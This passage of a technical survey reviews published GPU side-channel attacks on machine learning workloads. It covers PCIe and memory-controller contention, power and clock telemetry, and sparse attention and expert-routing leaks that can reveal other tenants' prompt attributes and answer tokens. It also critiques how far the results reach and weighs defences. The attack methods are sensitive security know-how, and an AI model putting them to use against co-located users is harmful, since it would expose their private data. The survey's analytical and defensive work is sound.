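*Invisible Probe* (Tan, Wan and colleagues) showed that the attacker does not need a GPU. The attack used a network card behind the same PCIe switch as the victim's GPU. The card supported remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets another computer read a server's memory without involving the server's CPU. The attacker sent a stream of read requests from a second machine and timed the replies, which took longer when the GPU's traffic filled the shared connection. A classifier inferred from the sequence of delays which website the victim was viewing, with 96.3% accuracy, and which neural network the victim was training.

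Side and colleagues doubt that this arrangement is common, because GPUs nearly always have their own PCIe lanes to the CPU. That fairly describes desktop computers, but large servers often have too few lanes. Tan and colleagues give the example of a server whose processor has only three 16-lane connections for eight GPUs, four fast drives and a network card. At 16 lanes each, the GPUs alone would need 128 lanes, and even two such processors provide only 96.

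Training is probably an easier target than answering queries, because each new batch of training data may have to cross PCIe. Once a language model's weights are in GPU memory, little more than the prompt and the answer needs to cross it.

### Delays in the server's main memory

Two GPUs can affect each other through main memory even if they share neither NVLink nor a PCIe switch. In the attack by Song and colleagues, a single thread on the attacker's GPU reads a buffer of pinned memory. Each value gives the location of the next, so the thread must finish one read before starting another. The attacker times blocks of these reads with that GPU's clock and needs no administrator rights, performance counters or access to the victim's GPU.

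The delays seem to come from address translation. Each GPU reaches main memory through an input/output memory management unit (IOMMU), which translates the GPU's addresses. The IOMMU keeps recent translations in a small cache and looks up any others in tables in main memory. These lookups compete with the attacker's reads for the memory controller. The GPUs in the main experiment had separate IOMMUs, so the victim could not have displaced the attacker's cached translations.

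A victim that keeps writing to the same few pages of memory needs few lookups, while one that moves through many pages needs more. Song and colleagues compared the two at the same speed, 4 gigabytes per second. Writing to a small region left the attacker's read time almost unchanged, but writing to a large region added 80 nanoseconds. The delay grew with the size of the region up to about 24 MiB, or roughly 6,000 pages of 4 KiB, and then levelled off. The researchers summarise the relationship as

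delay ≈ *k* × bandwidth × *f*(footprint),

where *k* is a constant and *f* rises from almost zero for a small region to a maximum for a large one. They say that the delay tracks the number of pages and not the bandwidth, but their measurements show that bandwidth matters too once the region is large. Each additional gigabyte per second added about 1 nanosecond with a region of 8 MiB and 3.8 nanoseconds with one of 128 MiB.

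To test this explanation, Song and colleagues turned the IOMMU's address translation off and on again. The victim added a delay of 70 to 79 nanoseconds with translation on, no measurable delay with it off, and 70 nanoseconds after they restored it. This is strong evidence that the delay depends on the IOMMU. It does not prove that lookups cause the delay, because turning off translation may change other parts of the path to memory, and they could not count the lookups directly. They ran this test on only one of their three machines because they did not administer the other two.

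Moving the victim showed that it and the attacker compete for the memory controller. On a server with two processors, each with its own memory controller, the attacker's reads normally took 845 nanoseconds. A victim using the same controller added 336 nanoseconds, while a victim using the other added 0.3. Moving the attacker to the second processor gave nearly the same result.

The delay also depends on the direction of the victim's traffic. Writes from the victim's GPU to main memory caused the strong delay, but reads of a region of the same size changed the attacker's timing by less than 1 nanosecond.

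### Measuring the length of an answer

A language model that fits in its GPU's memory has little need to write to main memory, so Song and colleagues targeted models that use CPU offloading, which keeps part of a model in main memory when the GPU is too small to hold it all. In one test, the model read about 8 gigabytes of weights per second from main memory and wrote back about 1 gigabyte per second of activations and KV cache data. Only the writes would have caused the delay, and they added just 6 nanoseconds to reads of 872 nanoseconds. The attacker therefore had to combine many readings to tell when the model was generating text.

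On the two-processor server, where the signal was stronger, the attacker also estimated the length of each answer. A detector compares the read time with its recent average and marks when the read time rises and when it falls back. The interval between the rise and the fall grows with the number of tokens, because each token needs another decode step. The attacker learns this relationship from one run of the victim's program and applies it to a new run.

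The attacker's estimates of answer length had a Spearman rank correlation of about 0.99 with the true lengths. This correlation is 1 if the attacker ranks every answer correctly from shortest to longest and about 0 if the ranking is random, but it does not measure how many tokens the estimates are off by. Across five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, it ranged from 0.95 to 0.998. In these tests, the experimenters set the length of each answer in advance. When the model could stop by itself, up to a limit of 256 tokens, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80.

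These figures all exclude runs in which the detector failed to separate the requests. With the three larger models, the attack worked in six of nine fresh runs. In the other three, the normal read time drifted until the detector missed requests, or the detector split single answers into many pieces. Requests also had to be at least a couple of seconds apart. With gaps of one second or less, the detector merged neighbouring answers. When the model answered two requests at once, the detector found only two periods of activity across 60 requests.

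The attack also needs other traffic in main memory to amplify the signal. On an otherwise idle server, the attacker detected none of 30 test periods without this traffic and all 30 after generating it itself. The timing thread alone did not slow the victim, but an operator could notice the extra traffic. On the simpler task of sorting answers into short, medium and long, the attack did no better for most models than a rough measure of how busy the victim was.

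### Detecting refusals

The attacker can also guess whether a model refused a request, if its refusals are much shorter than its answers. The attacker uses the same detector, with the same weaknesses, but only has to decide whether each period of activity was long or short.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 95.5% balanced accuracy on 44 prompts |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 65% and 82% in two runs; detector failed in the third |
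| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | No better than chance in one run; detector failed in two |
| Mistral, 7 billion | No usable difference in length |

The best result comes from a single run of the smallest model. The attack failed on Llama, even though its refusals took 90 to 120 seconds less than its answers and should have been easy to recognise. Mistral refused only 2 of 22 requests it should have refused and answered the rest at full length.

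### A server that did not leak

Offloading does not always make a model detectable. Song and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion parameters on vLLM with LMCache, which moves KV cache data between the GPU and main memory. They scored detection by AUC, the probability that a random reading taken during activity is higher than one taken while the model is idle. The attack scored between 0.495 and 0.497 in four configurations, where chance is 0.5. One configuration processed 48 requests at once and wrote 8.47 gigabytes per second at its peak.

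The likely reason is that LMCache writes in bursts of about 16 milliseconds and writes nothing most of the time. In a separate test with artificial traffic, a steady stream of 50 gigabytes per second gave an AUC of 0.85. Short bursts at the same peak speed gave 0.54, but their average was only 8 gigabytes per second. A steady stream at that average gave only 0.57, so the average load may matter more than the bursts.

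Song and colleagues suggest that a victim needs to write more than about 2 gigabytes per second on average to be detected. That threshold comes from one machine, and on another the attacker detected a model that wrote less than 1 gigabyte per second. The model that leaked most clearly under a second serving system, SGLang, wrote about 6 gigabytes per second almost without pause, but it also ran on a different machine from the vLLM test. The evidence therefore supports a risk to models that continuously offload to main memory, but not to language model servers in general.

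The attack worked between containers and between ordinary users. The researchers did not test it between virtual machines, which cloud providers more often use to separate customers, or between confidential virtual machines. Two cooperating programs could use the same delays to send 20 bits per second with at most 2% of them wrong, so a 256-bit key would take about 13 seconds. The cache channel in *Spy in the GPU-box* carried 3.95 megabytes per second, over a million times more, but required access to the other GPU's memory.

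### Separating tenants or hiding their footprint

An operator can almost eliminate the delay by giving tenants who don't trust each other separate memory controllers. This requires keeping each tenant's data in the memory attached to the right processor, and it limits how many tenants can share a server. The two-processor test machine had six GPUs, but the method Song and colleagues tested could separate only two groups of tenants.

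The victim can instead use footprint flattening, accessing extra pages as padding so that different kinds of work cover the same amount of memory. In a test with artificial workloads, an attacker retrained against the defence tried to tell a small footprint from a large one. Its balanced accuracy was 96% without padding, 70% with 64 MiB of padding and 47% with 256 MiB, which is no better than guessing. The researchers did not measure how much the padding would slow a real model.

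They also did not test flattening against the attacks on answer length and refusals, and it may not stop them. Those attacks measure how long the victim's activity lasts, so a victim that adds padding only while it generates text would still reveal when it starts and stops. To hide the length, it would have to keep adding padding between requests or for a fixed time after each answer.

Larger pages might help by reducing the number of translations, but Song and colleagues could not confirm that the IOMMU used the larger pages in their test. Turning off address translation removes the signal, but it also removes the protection that confines each GPU to its own tenant's memory.

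## What do power, clock and temperature readings reveal?

An operator can give each tenant separate cores, caches and memory controllers, but all the work on one GPU still draws on the same power supply and heats the same chip. The driver normally lets any program read the GPU's power, temperature and clock speed. A spy can therefore watch a victim without running a kernel or competing for any hardware.

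### Why power depends on the computation

A transistor uses energy each time it switches, so a GPU draws more power when more of its circuits are busy. Vamja, Ray and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances* that power rose with both arithmetic and memory traffic. On an A100, a benchmark of dense matrix multiplications drew more power than a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which kept the arithmetic units less busy. Prefill should likewise draw more power than decode, at least for long prompts, because decode spends much of its time waiting for memory.

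Every GPU also has limits on power, temperature and clock speed. If a computation would exceed the power or temperature limit, the GPU lowers its clock speed and voltage. Taneja, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Hot Pixels*, showed that whichever limit a chip reaches determines which readings leak:

| What limits the chip | Readings that vary with the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Clock speed and temperature | AMD RX 6600 |
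| Temperature | Clock speed and power | Apple laptop without a fan |
| Maximum clock speed | Power and temperature | NVIDIA RTX 3060 |

The RX 6600 kept its power near 100 watts by running additions at about 2.5 GHz and integer divisions at 2.16 GHz. A computation that needs 250 million clock cycles takes 100 milliseconds at 2.5 GHz and 116 at 2.16 GHz. A power limit can turn a difference in power into a difference in time, which a program can measure without access to telemetry. MIG instances share one power budget, so a spy might detect heavy work on another instance by timing its own kernels, but only while the board is at its limit. Taneja and colleagues did not test this attack.

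Researchers found that power depends on the data as well as the type of operation. As they changed the bits of the numbers in a calculation from all zeros to all ones, the RX 6600's clock speed fell steadily. They used this effect to read pixels that a web browser was hiding from them. A white pixel consists of 24 ones and a black pixel of 24 zeros, so drawing white pixels lowered the clock speed more and took longer. The difference in drawing time disappeared when they fixed the clock speed.

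This attack took about 8 seconds per pixel on the RX 6600, and the researchers put their overall limit at about 0.1 bits per second. They amplified the signal by copying the hidden pixel across the whole browser window and processing it hundreds of times, which a neural network would not do with a secret number.

Readings can also differ between machines with the same chip. Taneja and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise 100 websites from the GPU power and clock speed of an Apple desktop. Its first guess was right 51% of the time on that desktop and 27% on a laptop with the same type of chip, compared with 1% by chance.

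### What an ordinary user can read

NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* lists power, temperature, clock speeds, utilisation and memory among the readings NVML provides. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) report in *Part-time Power Measurements* that reading power does not require administrator rights. They tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs by running a program that switched between heavy work and idling, then comparing the reported power with the program's known pattern and, where possible, with an external meter.

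| GPU and reading | New value every | Period averaged |
|---|---|---|
| P100 and V100 | 20 ms | 10 ms |
| Turing GPUs | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| A100 | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| Other Ampere GPUs and Ada Lovelace, default | 100 ms | 1 second |
| Other Ampere GPUs and Ada Lovelace, "instant" option | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| H100, default | 100 ms | 1 second |
| H100, "instant" option | 100 ms | 25 ms |

An attacker who reads the power more often than the value updates only gets repeated values. On the A100, and on the H100 with the "instant" option, the readings also cover only a quarter of the running time. Yang and colleagues saw the reported power for one kernel on an A100 vary between 80 and 200 watts, depending on which part of the run the sensor measured. The readings were typically within 5% of the true power. For any one GPU, the error was almost exactly proportional to the power, so it barely affects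 comparisons between programs on the same chip.

NVML also has a counter for the total energy the GPU has used. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) relies on this counter because one-second averages are too slow to measure short decode phases. A program can calculate average power by dividing the increase between two readings by the time between them, so an increase of 30 joules in 0.1 seconds means an average of 300 watts. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) recommends this method to avoid the smoothing in ordinary power readings. A spy could use it too, although the counter's update rate would limit the detail.

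According to Vamja and colleagues, NVIDIA reports utilisation separately for each MIG instance but power only for the whole GPU. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* that an ordinary program running on an A100, in a container with access to only one small MIG instance, could read the whole board's power.

With several active tenants, a spy would have to work out whose activity caused each change, and simple subtraction may not be enough. When Vamja and colleagues ran two programs that used different types of core, the GPU drew much less power than they had predicted by adding the programs' separate effects.

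### What ten readings per second can show

A reading every 100 milliseconds is far too slow to separate a network's layers. Anwar and colleagues timed a matrix multiplication in RoBERTa at 236 microseconds, so about 420 such multiplications would fit between two readings. Even the A100's 25-millisecond measurement would average over about 100 of them. *PowerSensor3* (2025) notes that researchers who measure GPU energy often make their kernels run for orders of magnitude longer to get enough readings, but a spy cannot make a victim's layers run longer.

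A spy can learn some additional detail when a victim repeats the same work. Suppose the work repeats every 99 milliseconds, while an A100 updates its reading every 100. Each reading then falls 1 millisecond later in the victim's cycle, so after about ten seconds the spy has readings from every part of it. Yang and colleagues observed this effect, called aliasing, when their test program's cycle differed slightly from the sensor's. But each reading still averages 25 milliseconds of activity, which blurs any layer lasting less than 1 millisecond. A real victim's timing would also have to be very regular.

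The readings are much better suited to measuring how long a language model takes to answer. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, GPT-Neo 1.3B took about 0.06 seconds per answer token, so a 100-token answer would take 6 seconds and span 60 readings. If the spy can locate the start and end of the answer to within 0.1 seconds each, the measured duration will be off by at most 0.2 seconds, or about three tokens. For a model that produces 100 tokens per second, the same error would be 20 tokens. One-second averages make the measurement harder because they turn sudden changes in power into gradual slopes, and overlapping answers would be harder still to separate.

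Prefill can be too short to detect. Processing a 1,000-token prompt with an 8-billion-parameter model requires about 16 trillion operations, which take an H100 at least 16 milliseconds at its peak rate. A sensor that measures only 25 of every 100 milliseconds would miss a 16-millisecond phase more than half the time.

Training is easier to observe because its phases last longer. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) shows an H100 switching between high and low power during training, in both NVIDIA's readings and those of an external meter. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) cites earlier work that reliably detected language model training from one reading per second when the operator did not try to disguise it.

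That work is meant to help outside auditors detect undeclared training. Its main weakness for auditing is that the operator controls the software that reports the readings. A cloud tenant usually cannot alter what the driver reports to others, and so cannot hide from a spy in the same way. Auditors can also attach their own probe to the power cable and take millions of readings per second, but that requires physical access.

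### Recognising a network from its power

Power readings can identify a network without separating its layers, because different networks keep the GPU busy to different degrees. Arefin and Serwadda (2021), in *Deep Neural Exposure*, tested this with ten well-known image-recognition architectures, including AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11. In their scenario, the attacker buys a program containing a hidden network and runs it on a personal computer, and so has sole use of the GPU and can choose every input.

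The researchers fed each network 100 images on an RTX 2060 and used GPU-Z, a free monitoring tool, to record six power readings, including those for the whole board, the chip and the memory. GPU-Z took 100 samples per second, but many may have been repeats. Yang and colleagues found that other GPUs of the same generation updated their power reading only ten times per second.

| Test | Best accuracy | Chance |
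|---|---|---|
| Ten architectures, random images | 82.8% | 10% |
| Ten architectures, pictures of cats and dogs | 73.6% | 10% |
| Assigning 32 unfamiliar variants to seven architectures | up to 41% | 14% |

The chance level for the variants assumes that the architectures are equally common. The drop to 41% suggests that the higher scores came in large part from matching a network to recordings of itself. The training and test data also came from the same recordings. Power readings from the main supply cable were mostly between about 24.5 and 27 watts for all ten networks, so small changes in temperature or background activity might have helped the classifier tell the recordings apart.

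An attacker with this much control over the computer has better options, such as the kernel profiles that Anwar and colleagues used. Power readings matter more to an attacker who has no access to the victim's program.

In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who is a tenant in one virtual machine and reads the power and temperature of a GPU that a victim in another is using. They recorded transformers on an NVIDIA A40 for two minutes at a time, taking seven readings per second. Each model processed inputs continuously, and they let the GPU cool to 28 °C before each recording.

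| What the classifier identified | Average accuracy | Number of options |
|---|---|---|
| Family of language model | 89% | 4 |
| Family of image-recognition model | 84.75% | 4 |
| Model within a known family | 100% | 2 to 4 |

Half of the eight language models belonged to Google's T5 family, so always guessing T5 would score 50%, not 25%. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the last row as extracting the number of layers or attention heads (parts of a layer that relate tokens to one another in parallel). But these numbers differed between models within each family, so the classifier only had to recognise which known model was running, without inferring the numbers for an unfamiliar design.

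The recordings were almost certainly too coarse to show individual layers, because Ampere GPUs such as the A40 report one-second power averages by default. The classifier probably relied on the overall power level and how quickly the chip warmed up. Larger models generally drew more power, but longer inputs or a different batch size could also change the power level. The classifier still identified the family with an average accuracy of 89% while another program multiplied matrices, so it could apparently tolerate some background activity.

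Chaudhuri and colleagues describe an attack across MIG instances, but the A40 does not support MIG. They showed that board readings can distinguish known models, and Fu and colleagues' access test showed that a MIG tenant may be able to obtain such readings. Neither study identified a model from another MIG instance.

### Using power as a stopwatch

Fu and colleagues used power readings to measure small differences in a language model's running time. They targeted a version of IBM's Granite 4.0, a mixture-of-experts model that keeps a compressed record of the earlier conversation. That record influences which experts the model uses for new text. The software launched each expert's work separately, so a batch that used more experts took longer.

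In a test of this effect, the model processed the same eight public tokens for 16 conversations at once. When all 16 were copies of a reference conversation, the model ran 1,920 groups of expert computations. Replacing one copy with a private conversation added between 209 and 465 groups. The work was repeated many times so that the extra groups would noticeably lengthen the run.

The spy read the whole board's power every 20 milliseconds and looked for the drop at the end of the run. It tested each moment as a possible end point and chose the one that best split the recording into a steady high level and a steady low level. The power level did not matter as long as the drop was visible. In a validation test, the private conversation delayed the drop by an average of 1.09 seconds, and the spy's estimates of the run's length were off by an average of 0.31 seconds.

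The spy estimated the ages of 60 fictional people whose writing the model had read, using delays measured against four reference conversations. Its average error was 7.8 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age. The error rose to 9.6 years in a more realistic test, in which the same ordinary account sent the public text and took the power readings.

These are modest gains for a demanding attack. The first test took 320 seconds of measurements per person, and the researchers kept other jobs out of the victim's MIG instance. In the more realistic test, the service let the attacker add text to the victim's saved conversation. Software that combines the experts' work into a fixed set of kernels might also remove most of the timing difference.

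Two cooperating programs can create a much clearer signal. In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) used board power readings to send such a signal to a neighbouring MIG instance.

### Restricting the readings

When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their attack, NVIDIA replied that operators should disable telemetry for MIG and confidential computing. Operators cannot assume that MIG does this automatically, because it did not on the A100 that Fu and colleagues tested. Linux has already adopted a stricter default for processor power readings, blocking ordinary users' access after an attack called PLATYPUS used the readings to recover encryption keys.

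Chaudhuri and colleagues propose restricting power and temperature readings to administrators but letting ordinary users see utilisation and memory use. This would stop attacks that read power directly and still let operators monitor their hardware. But utilisation can also leak information, as Miao and colleagues showed with the load on the JPEG decoder.

Even if the readings were hidden, a program could still notice that its own work had slowed down. To remove that signal, an operator would have to fix the clock speed or keep the GPU far enough below its power and temperature limits that it never has to slow down. Either measure would lower performance somewhat, because the GPU could no longer speed up when a light workload left power to spare.

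## Can these channels expose what a user typed or what the model answered?

Most of the attacks described so far recognise a model or measure how long it runs. In an ordinary (dense) language model, every token passes through all the weights and attends to all earlier tokens. Two prompts of the same length therefore launch the same kernels on the same amounts of data, even if one asks about a holiday and the other about a cancer diagnosis. The values the kernels process differ and slightly change the chip's power draw, but Taneja and colleagues could read hidden data from that effect only very slowly. In practice, a spy learns about content only where the software does different work for different content.

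### Where the work depends on the words

A language model runs one decode step for each token of its answer, so the amount of work always depends on the answer's length. In *PAGE404*, a spy estimated token counts from another MIG instance, and Song and colleagues ranked answers by length from another GPU. Length can hint at content, for example when refusals are short, but many different answers share any given length.

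Four other features make the model's work depend on content. Developers added them to save time by letting the model skip work that a particular input does not need, so what it skips reveals something about that input.

- **Sparse attention** rereads only the earlier tokens that seem relevant to the current one. The relevant tokens depend on meaning, so the memory that the GPU reads does too.
- **Expert routing**, in a mixture-of-experts model, sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. Different words use different experts, which changes which weights the GPU reads and how much work each expert does.
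- **Early stopping** lets a network answer after its first few layers if it is already confident. Easy inputs then need less work than hard ones.
- **Speculative decoding** uses a fast method to guess several tokens ahead, and the main model checks the guesses together. Predictable text passes the check more often, so it needs fewer steps.

The evidence for the last two comes from outside the GPU. *GATEBLEED* (2025) distinguished early exits from full runs almost perfectly on a CPU's built-in matrix accelerator, and used the exits to infer whether an input had been in the training data.

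Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, attacked speculative decoding by counting the tokens that arrived in each step or measuring the sizes of the network packets that carried them. They identified which of 50 known prompts a user had sent with 78% to 100% accuracy, depending on the speculative decoding method, compared with 2% by chance. When the model's answers were more random, the lowest accuracy fell to 24%. A spy on the same GPU might see the same pattern in the timing of the steps, but they did not test this. Other attacks on language model services also use network traffic, or the faster response when two users' prompts share a cache.

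Sparse attention and expert routing have produced the most detailed attacks on GPUs.

### Sparse attention: which instructions the model rereads

*SPARLEAK* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) attacks both questions and answers. The victim is a service that puts the same public system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) before every user's question. In the paper's examples, the system prompt and question together are about 2,000 tokens long. The service keeps the system prompt's KV cache in GPU memory between requests, so the spy can monitor the same memory pages each time.

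The spy monitors only the memory pages that hold the instructions, not the memory that holds the user's question. This works because the question determines which instructions are relevant. When Chen and colleagues changed only the illness in a question, from obesity to asthma, the model reread different parts of the same instructions.

The attack uses a different measurement for each phase. During prefill, the spy runs the Invalidate+Compare method on selected slots of the L2 cache. The more often the victim reads a page, the more of the spy's values it displaces, which gives the spy a rough count of reads for each page. The model processes all the question's tokens in parallel, so each count combines their reads and the spy cannot tell which token caused which read.

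During decode, the spy uses the TLB, the cache of address translations. For each page of the victim's instructions, it has already found a page of its own whose translation competes for space in the TLB. It loads the translations for its own pages, waits about one decode step, and times a read from each page. A slow read suggests that the victim used the competing page. This gives the spy a yes or no for each instruction page at each token of the answer. Its waiting periods do not line up exactly with the decode steps, so it combines neighbouring readings by majority vote.

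A page holds data for several tokens, so the observed pattern mixes their reads together. Chen and colleagues found that a few tokens accounted for most reads of a busy page, while reads of a quiet page were spread more evenly across its tokens. They used this to estimate the pattern for each token. One classifier then maps the prefill pattern to an attribute of the question, such as the illness, and another maps each decode pattern to a token of the answer.

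To train the classifiers, the attacker runs a copy of the victim's model and records which tokens it selects. Collecting 5,000 questions took about an hour per model, and 2,000 to 3,000 answers took 13 to 20 hours. An attacker without a copy can instead send questions to the service while the spy program records GPU activity. That worked almost as well, but the attacker needs both an account on the service and a program on its GPU.

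Chen and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each with three kinds of sparse attention, on an NVIDIA L20. On average, the attack identified 90.9% of attributes and 87.3% of answer tokens. The table gives the range across the nine combinations for some of the attributes. The chance levels assume that the options are equally common.

| Attribute of the question | Number of options | Success | Chance |
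|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a patient | 2 | 90.6–100% | 50% |
| Blood type | 8 | 55.2–99.8% | 12.5% |
| Illness | 60 | 80.5–98.8% | 1.7% |
| Subject of a financial question | 70 | 80.3–94.8% | 1.4% |
| Location in a legal question | 20 | 82.3–91.9% | 5% |

The kind of sparse attention affected leakage more than the choice of model did. Methods that use a small trained network to pick the relevant tokens leaked the most, at about 95.5% on average. Methods that judge relevance from the model's internal activity leaked the least, at about 86.4%. Chen and colleagues suggest that more accurate selection leaves a clearer trace.

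### How far the SparLeak results reach

The attribute scores come from questions that favour the classifier. Chen and colleagues counted only questions that contained the attribute, so the scores don't measure how well the classifier recognises questions that mention no illness. They also generated the health questions from templates, which are more predictable than real users' wording, and drew the training and test questions from the same collections.

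A classifier that recovers an average of 87.3% of tokens would make about 38 errors in a 300-token answer. It can output only a fixed set of tokens that appeared in its training answers. This limit matters most for unusual names and numbers, which may be the most sensitive part of an answer. Common words and punctuation make up much of any text and are easier to guess, so comparing the accuracy with a low chance level based on vocabulary size would make the attack look more effective than it is.

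The step that estimates individual tokens has a surprisingly large effect. For illnesses on LLaMA3-8B with a trained selector, it raised success from 74.4% to 98.7%. It adds no new measurements, so it must help by putting the page counts in a form the classifier can learn from more easily.

It is also unclear how the decode measurement could be so precise. On the GPUs that Zhang and colleagues mapped, one TLB entry holds 16 translations and normally covers 32 MB. Chen and colleagues estimate that a token takes up 10 to 30 KB of KV cache in each layer, so 32 MB holds 1,100 to 3,300 tokens. If the L20 works the same way, one entry could cover most or all of the instructions in a layer, and the spy could not tell which part the model had reread. Smaller pages would help, but 64 KB pages would still put roughly 35 to 100 tokens in each entry. Chen and colleagues assumed 5 to 20 tokens per page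 in their separate test of how blurring affects the attack. Replication on other GPUs would therefore be especially valuable for the token results.

Several ordinary changes would each remove a condition the attack needs. A model with dense attention rereads everything. If the service restarts or moves its KV cache, the spy has to find the competing pages again. A server that answers several users at once mixes their reads of the shared instructions into one pattern. MIG would block the prefill measurement because it divides the L2 cache, and it would probably weaken the decode measurement too.

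Chen and colleagues tested one defence, which replaces some of the selected tokens with random ones. They measured answer quality with ROUGE, a score for how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. These are the results for LLaMA3-8B on financial questions:

| Selected tokens replaced | Attack success | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 0.48 |
| 10% | 84.9% | 0.35 |
| 20% | 79.9% | 0.24 |
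| 30% | 72.7% | 0.16 |

The strongest setting gave too little protection for the quality it lost. It removed two-thirds of the ROUGE score, and the attack was still right almost three-quarters of the time. Qwen3-8B kept more of its quality, with its score falling from 0.42 to 0.26, but the attack still succeeded 76% of the time. Reading extra pages that the model does not need would preserve the answers because it would not change the selection, but it would lose some of the speed that sparse attention provides. Chen and colleagues did not measure that slowdown.

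Newer serving systems could also make sparse attention visible outside the GPU. *ANOR* (2026) describes systems that keep the full KV cache in the server's main memory and only part of it on the GPU, so the system must fetch any selected entry that is not on the GPU. In *HiSparse* (2026), every selected entry must arrive before the layer's attention kernel can run. Traffic between the GPU and main memory then depends on how much the selection changes from one token to the next. A spy might detect that traffic as congestion on PCIe. The attack by Song and colleagues would be less suitable, because reads from main memory hardly affected its timing.

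### Expert routing: which parts of the network run

In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked mixture-of-experts models. Their main target, DeepSeek-V2 Lite, has 64 experts in each of 26 layers and sends each token to six experts per layer. Prompts about related subjects use similar experts. Of the 1,664 experts, 353 had clearly different workloads for prompts about the common cold and prompts about haemophilia, but only 85 did for liver cancer and colon cancer.

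As with sparse attention, prefill reveals less detail than decode. The software first groups the prompt's tokens by expert, then runs the experts one after another. For a 50-token prompt, each layer makes 300 assignments, six per token, and an observer can at best learn how many went to each of the 64 experts. Decode processes only one new token at a time, so the observer can learn exactly which six experts that token used.

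On a GPU, Ding and colleagues used NVIDIA's profiling tool Nsight to measure each expert's workload during prefill. Each expert runs a kernel whose thread count is proportional to the number of tokens the expert handles. For decode, they used the TLB. The spy reads 4 GB of its own data to clear out the old translations, lets the model produce one token, and then times a read from each expert's weights. A fast read means the translation is back in the TLB, so the model has just used that expert. The method correctly identified 94.3% of the active experts.

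The attacker trains a classifier on expert selections recorded directly from a copy of the model, then applies it to the side-channel readings. On an NVIDIA A6000, the attack identified with 99.8% accuracy which of 116 illnesses a prompt mentioned and recovered 82.5% of the tokens in the model's answers.

The prompts in that test filled in known templates, such as a request for advice about a patient of a given age, gender and blood type. Ding and colleagues also tried other prompts, using the true expert workloads instead of side-channel readings. These scores are therefore the highest an attacker with perfect readings could have achieved with the same classifier, compared with 0.9% for random guessing.

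| Prompt | DeepSeek-V2 Lite (64 experts) | Qwen1.5-MoE (60 experts) | TinyMixtral (4 experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known template, short | 99.9% | 100% | 47.3% |
| Template not in the training data | 95.4% | 96.8% | 16.6% |
| Free-form, short | 56.5% | 74.4% | 9.5% |
| Free-form, long | 68.8% | 94.5% | 8.2% |

A model with many specialised experts leaks far more than one with a few general ones. On the first two models, longer free-form prompts made the illness easier to identify but the blood type harder to identify. This is probably because a longer description contains more information about the illness, while the blood type is still a single detail among more words.

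The recovered answers kept the general meaning but changed some details, even when the classifier had the true list of experts. An answer about NVIDIA's first GeForce processor gave its launch year as 1989 instead of 1999, and the Latin name of the house mouse came out as nonsense. A classifier trained on medical answers recovered 67.8% of the tokens in general answers, compared with 93.6% for one trained on the same kind of text.

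The same workloads also reveal information about images given to a model. Ding and colleagues used the true workloads of a model that also accepts images to guess which of 300 celebrities a photograph showed. The first guess was right 25% of the time, compared with 0.3% by chance. They also report 85% average accuracy on facial features, but this is weaker evidence because several features, such as baldness, are uncommon, so always answering "no" would also score well.

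### The conditions for the MoEcho attack

Both GPU measurements require unusual access. Ding and colleagues say that Nsight does not need administrator rights, but NVIDIA's default settings prevent ordinary users from reading performance counters. The tool also has to report the victim's own kernels. The prefill attack is therefore closer to the profiler attacks in *EZClone* than to an attack by a stranger who measures contention.

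In the decode attack, the spy reads from the victim's expert weights, so both programs must have access to the same copy in GPU memory. Two customers who load the same public model normally have separate copies. The spy must also run between one token and the next. The share of experts it identified correctly fell from 94.3% to 85.1% when one other program ran the same model at the same time, and to 68.3% when three did.

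Ding and colleagues did not test batches, in which one model processes several users' tokens together. *XShare* (2026) reports that a model used 62% of the experts in a layer for a batch of 32 tokens and 95% for a batch of 64. For a single token, DeepSeek-V2 Lite uses 9%. A spy that can only tell whether an expert ran learns almost nothing when nearly all of them run at every step. A spy that can count each expert's tokens learns each expert's total for the batch, but not which user sent which token.

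The attack also relies on software that runs each expert separately. Many serving systems combine the experts' work into a fixed set of kernels. Fu and colleagues recorded 360 decode steps in one such system, vLLM, and every step launched the same 216 kernels. The launches therefore don't reveal which experts were used, although the GPU still reads different weights for different tokens.

Where software does run the experts separately, it can leak more than content. *PolicySniff* (Fu et al.) showed that the timing of expert routing can reveal which of two known system-prompt settings is in use.

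Better decoding would make any routing leak more serious. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) assumed that an attacker already had a perfect record of the experts each token used. Their target, gpt-oss-20b, picks four of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. There are 35,960 possible combinations, so one layer's choice can carry up to about 15 bits (log₂ 35,960). Identifying one token from the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18 bits. The choices in different layers overlap a lot, but Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that all 24 layers together carry up to 206 bits.

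Nuriyev and Kulp trained a decoder on 100 million tokens of web text and tested it on 32-token passages, also from the open web rather than filled-in templates. It recovered 63.1% of tokens when it considered each one alone and 91.2% when it considered the whole passage, because neighbouring words help to identify uncertain ones. Random errors in the record lowered the accuracy but did not eliminate the leak. They report that the decoder can also recover useful information from longer passages, but they did not systematically measure how accuracy changes with length. They did not collect any record through a side channel, so their result shows how much an attacker could recover from a clean record, but not whether an attacker on a shared GPU could obtain one. They also did not measure accuracy for records that cover only some layers or for a decoder trained on a different model.

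### Length, then topic, then text

| Secret | Strongest GPU result | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | Exact length 97.4% of the time, from another MIG instance | Known model, one request at a time |
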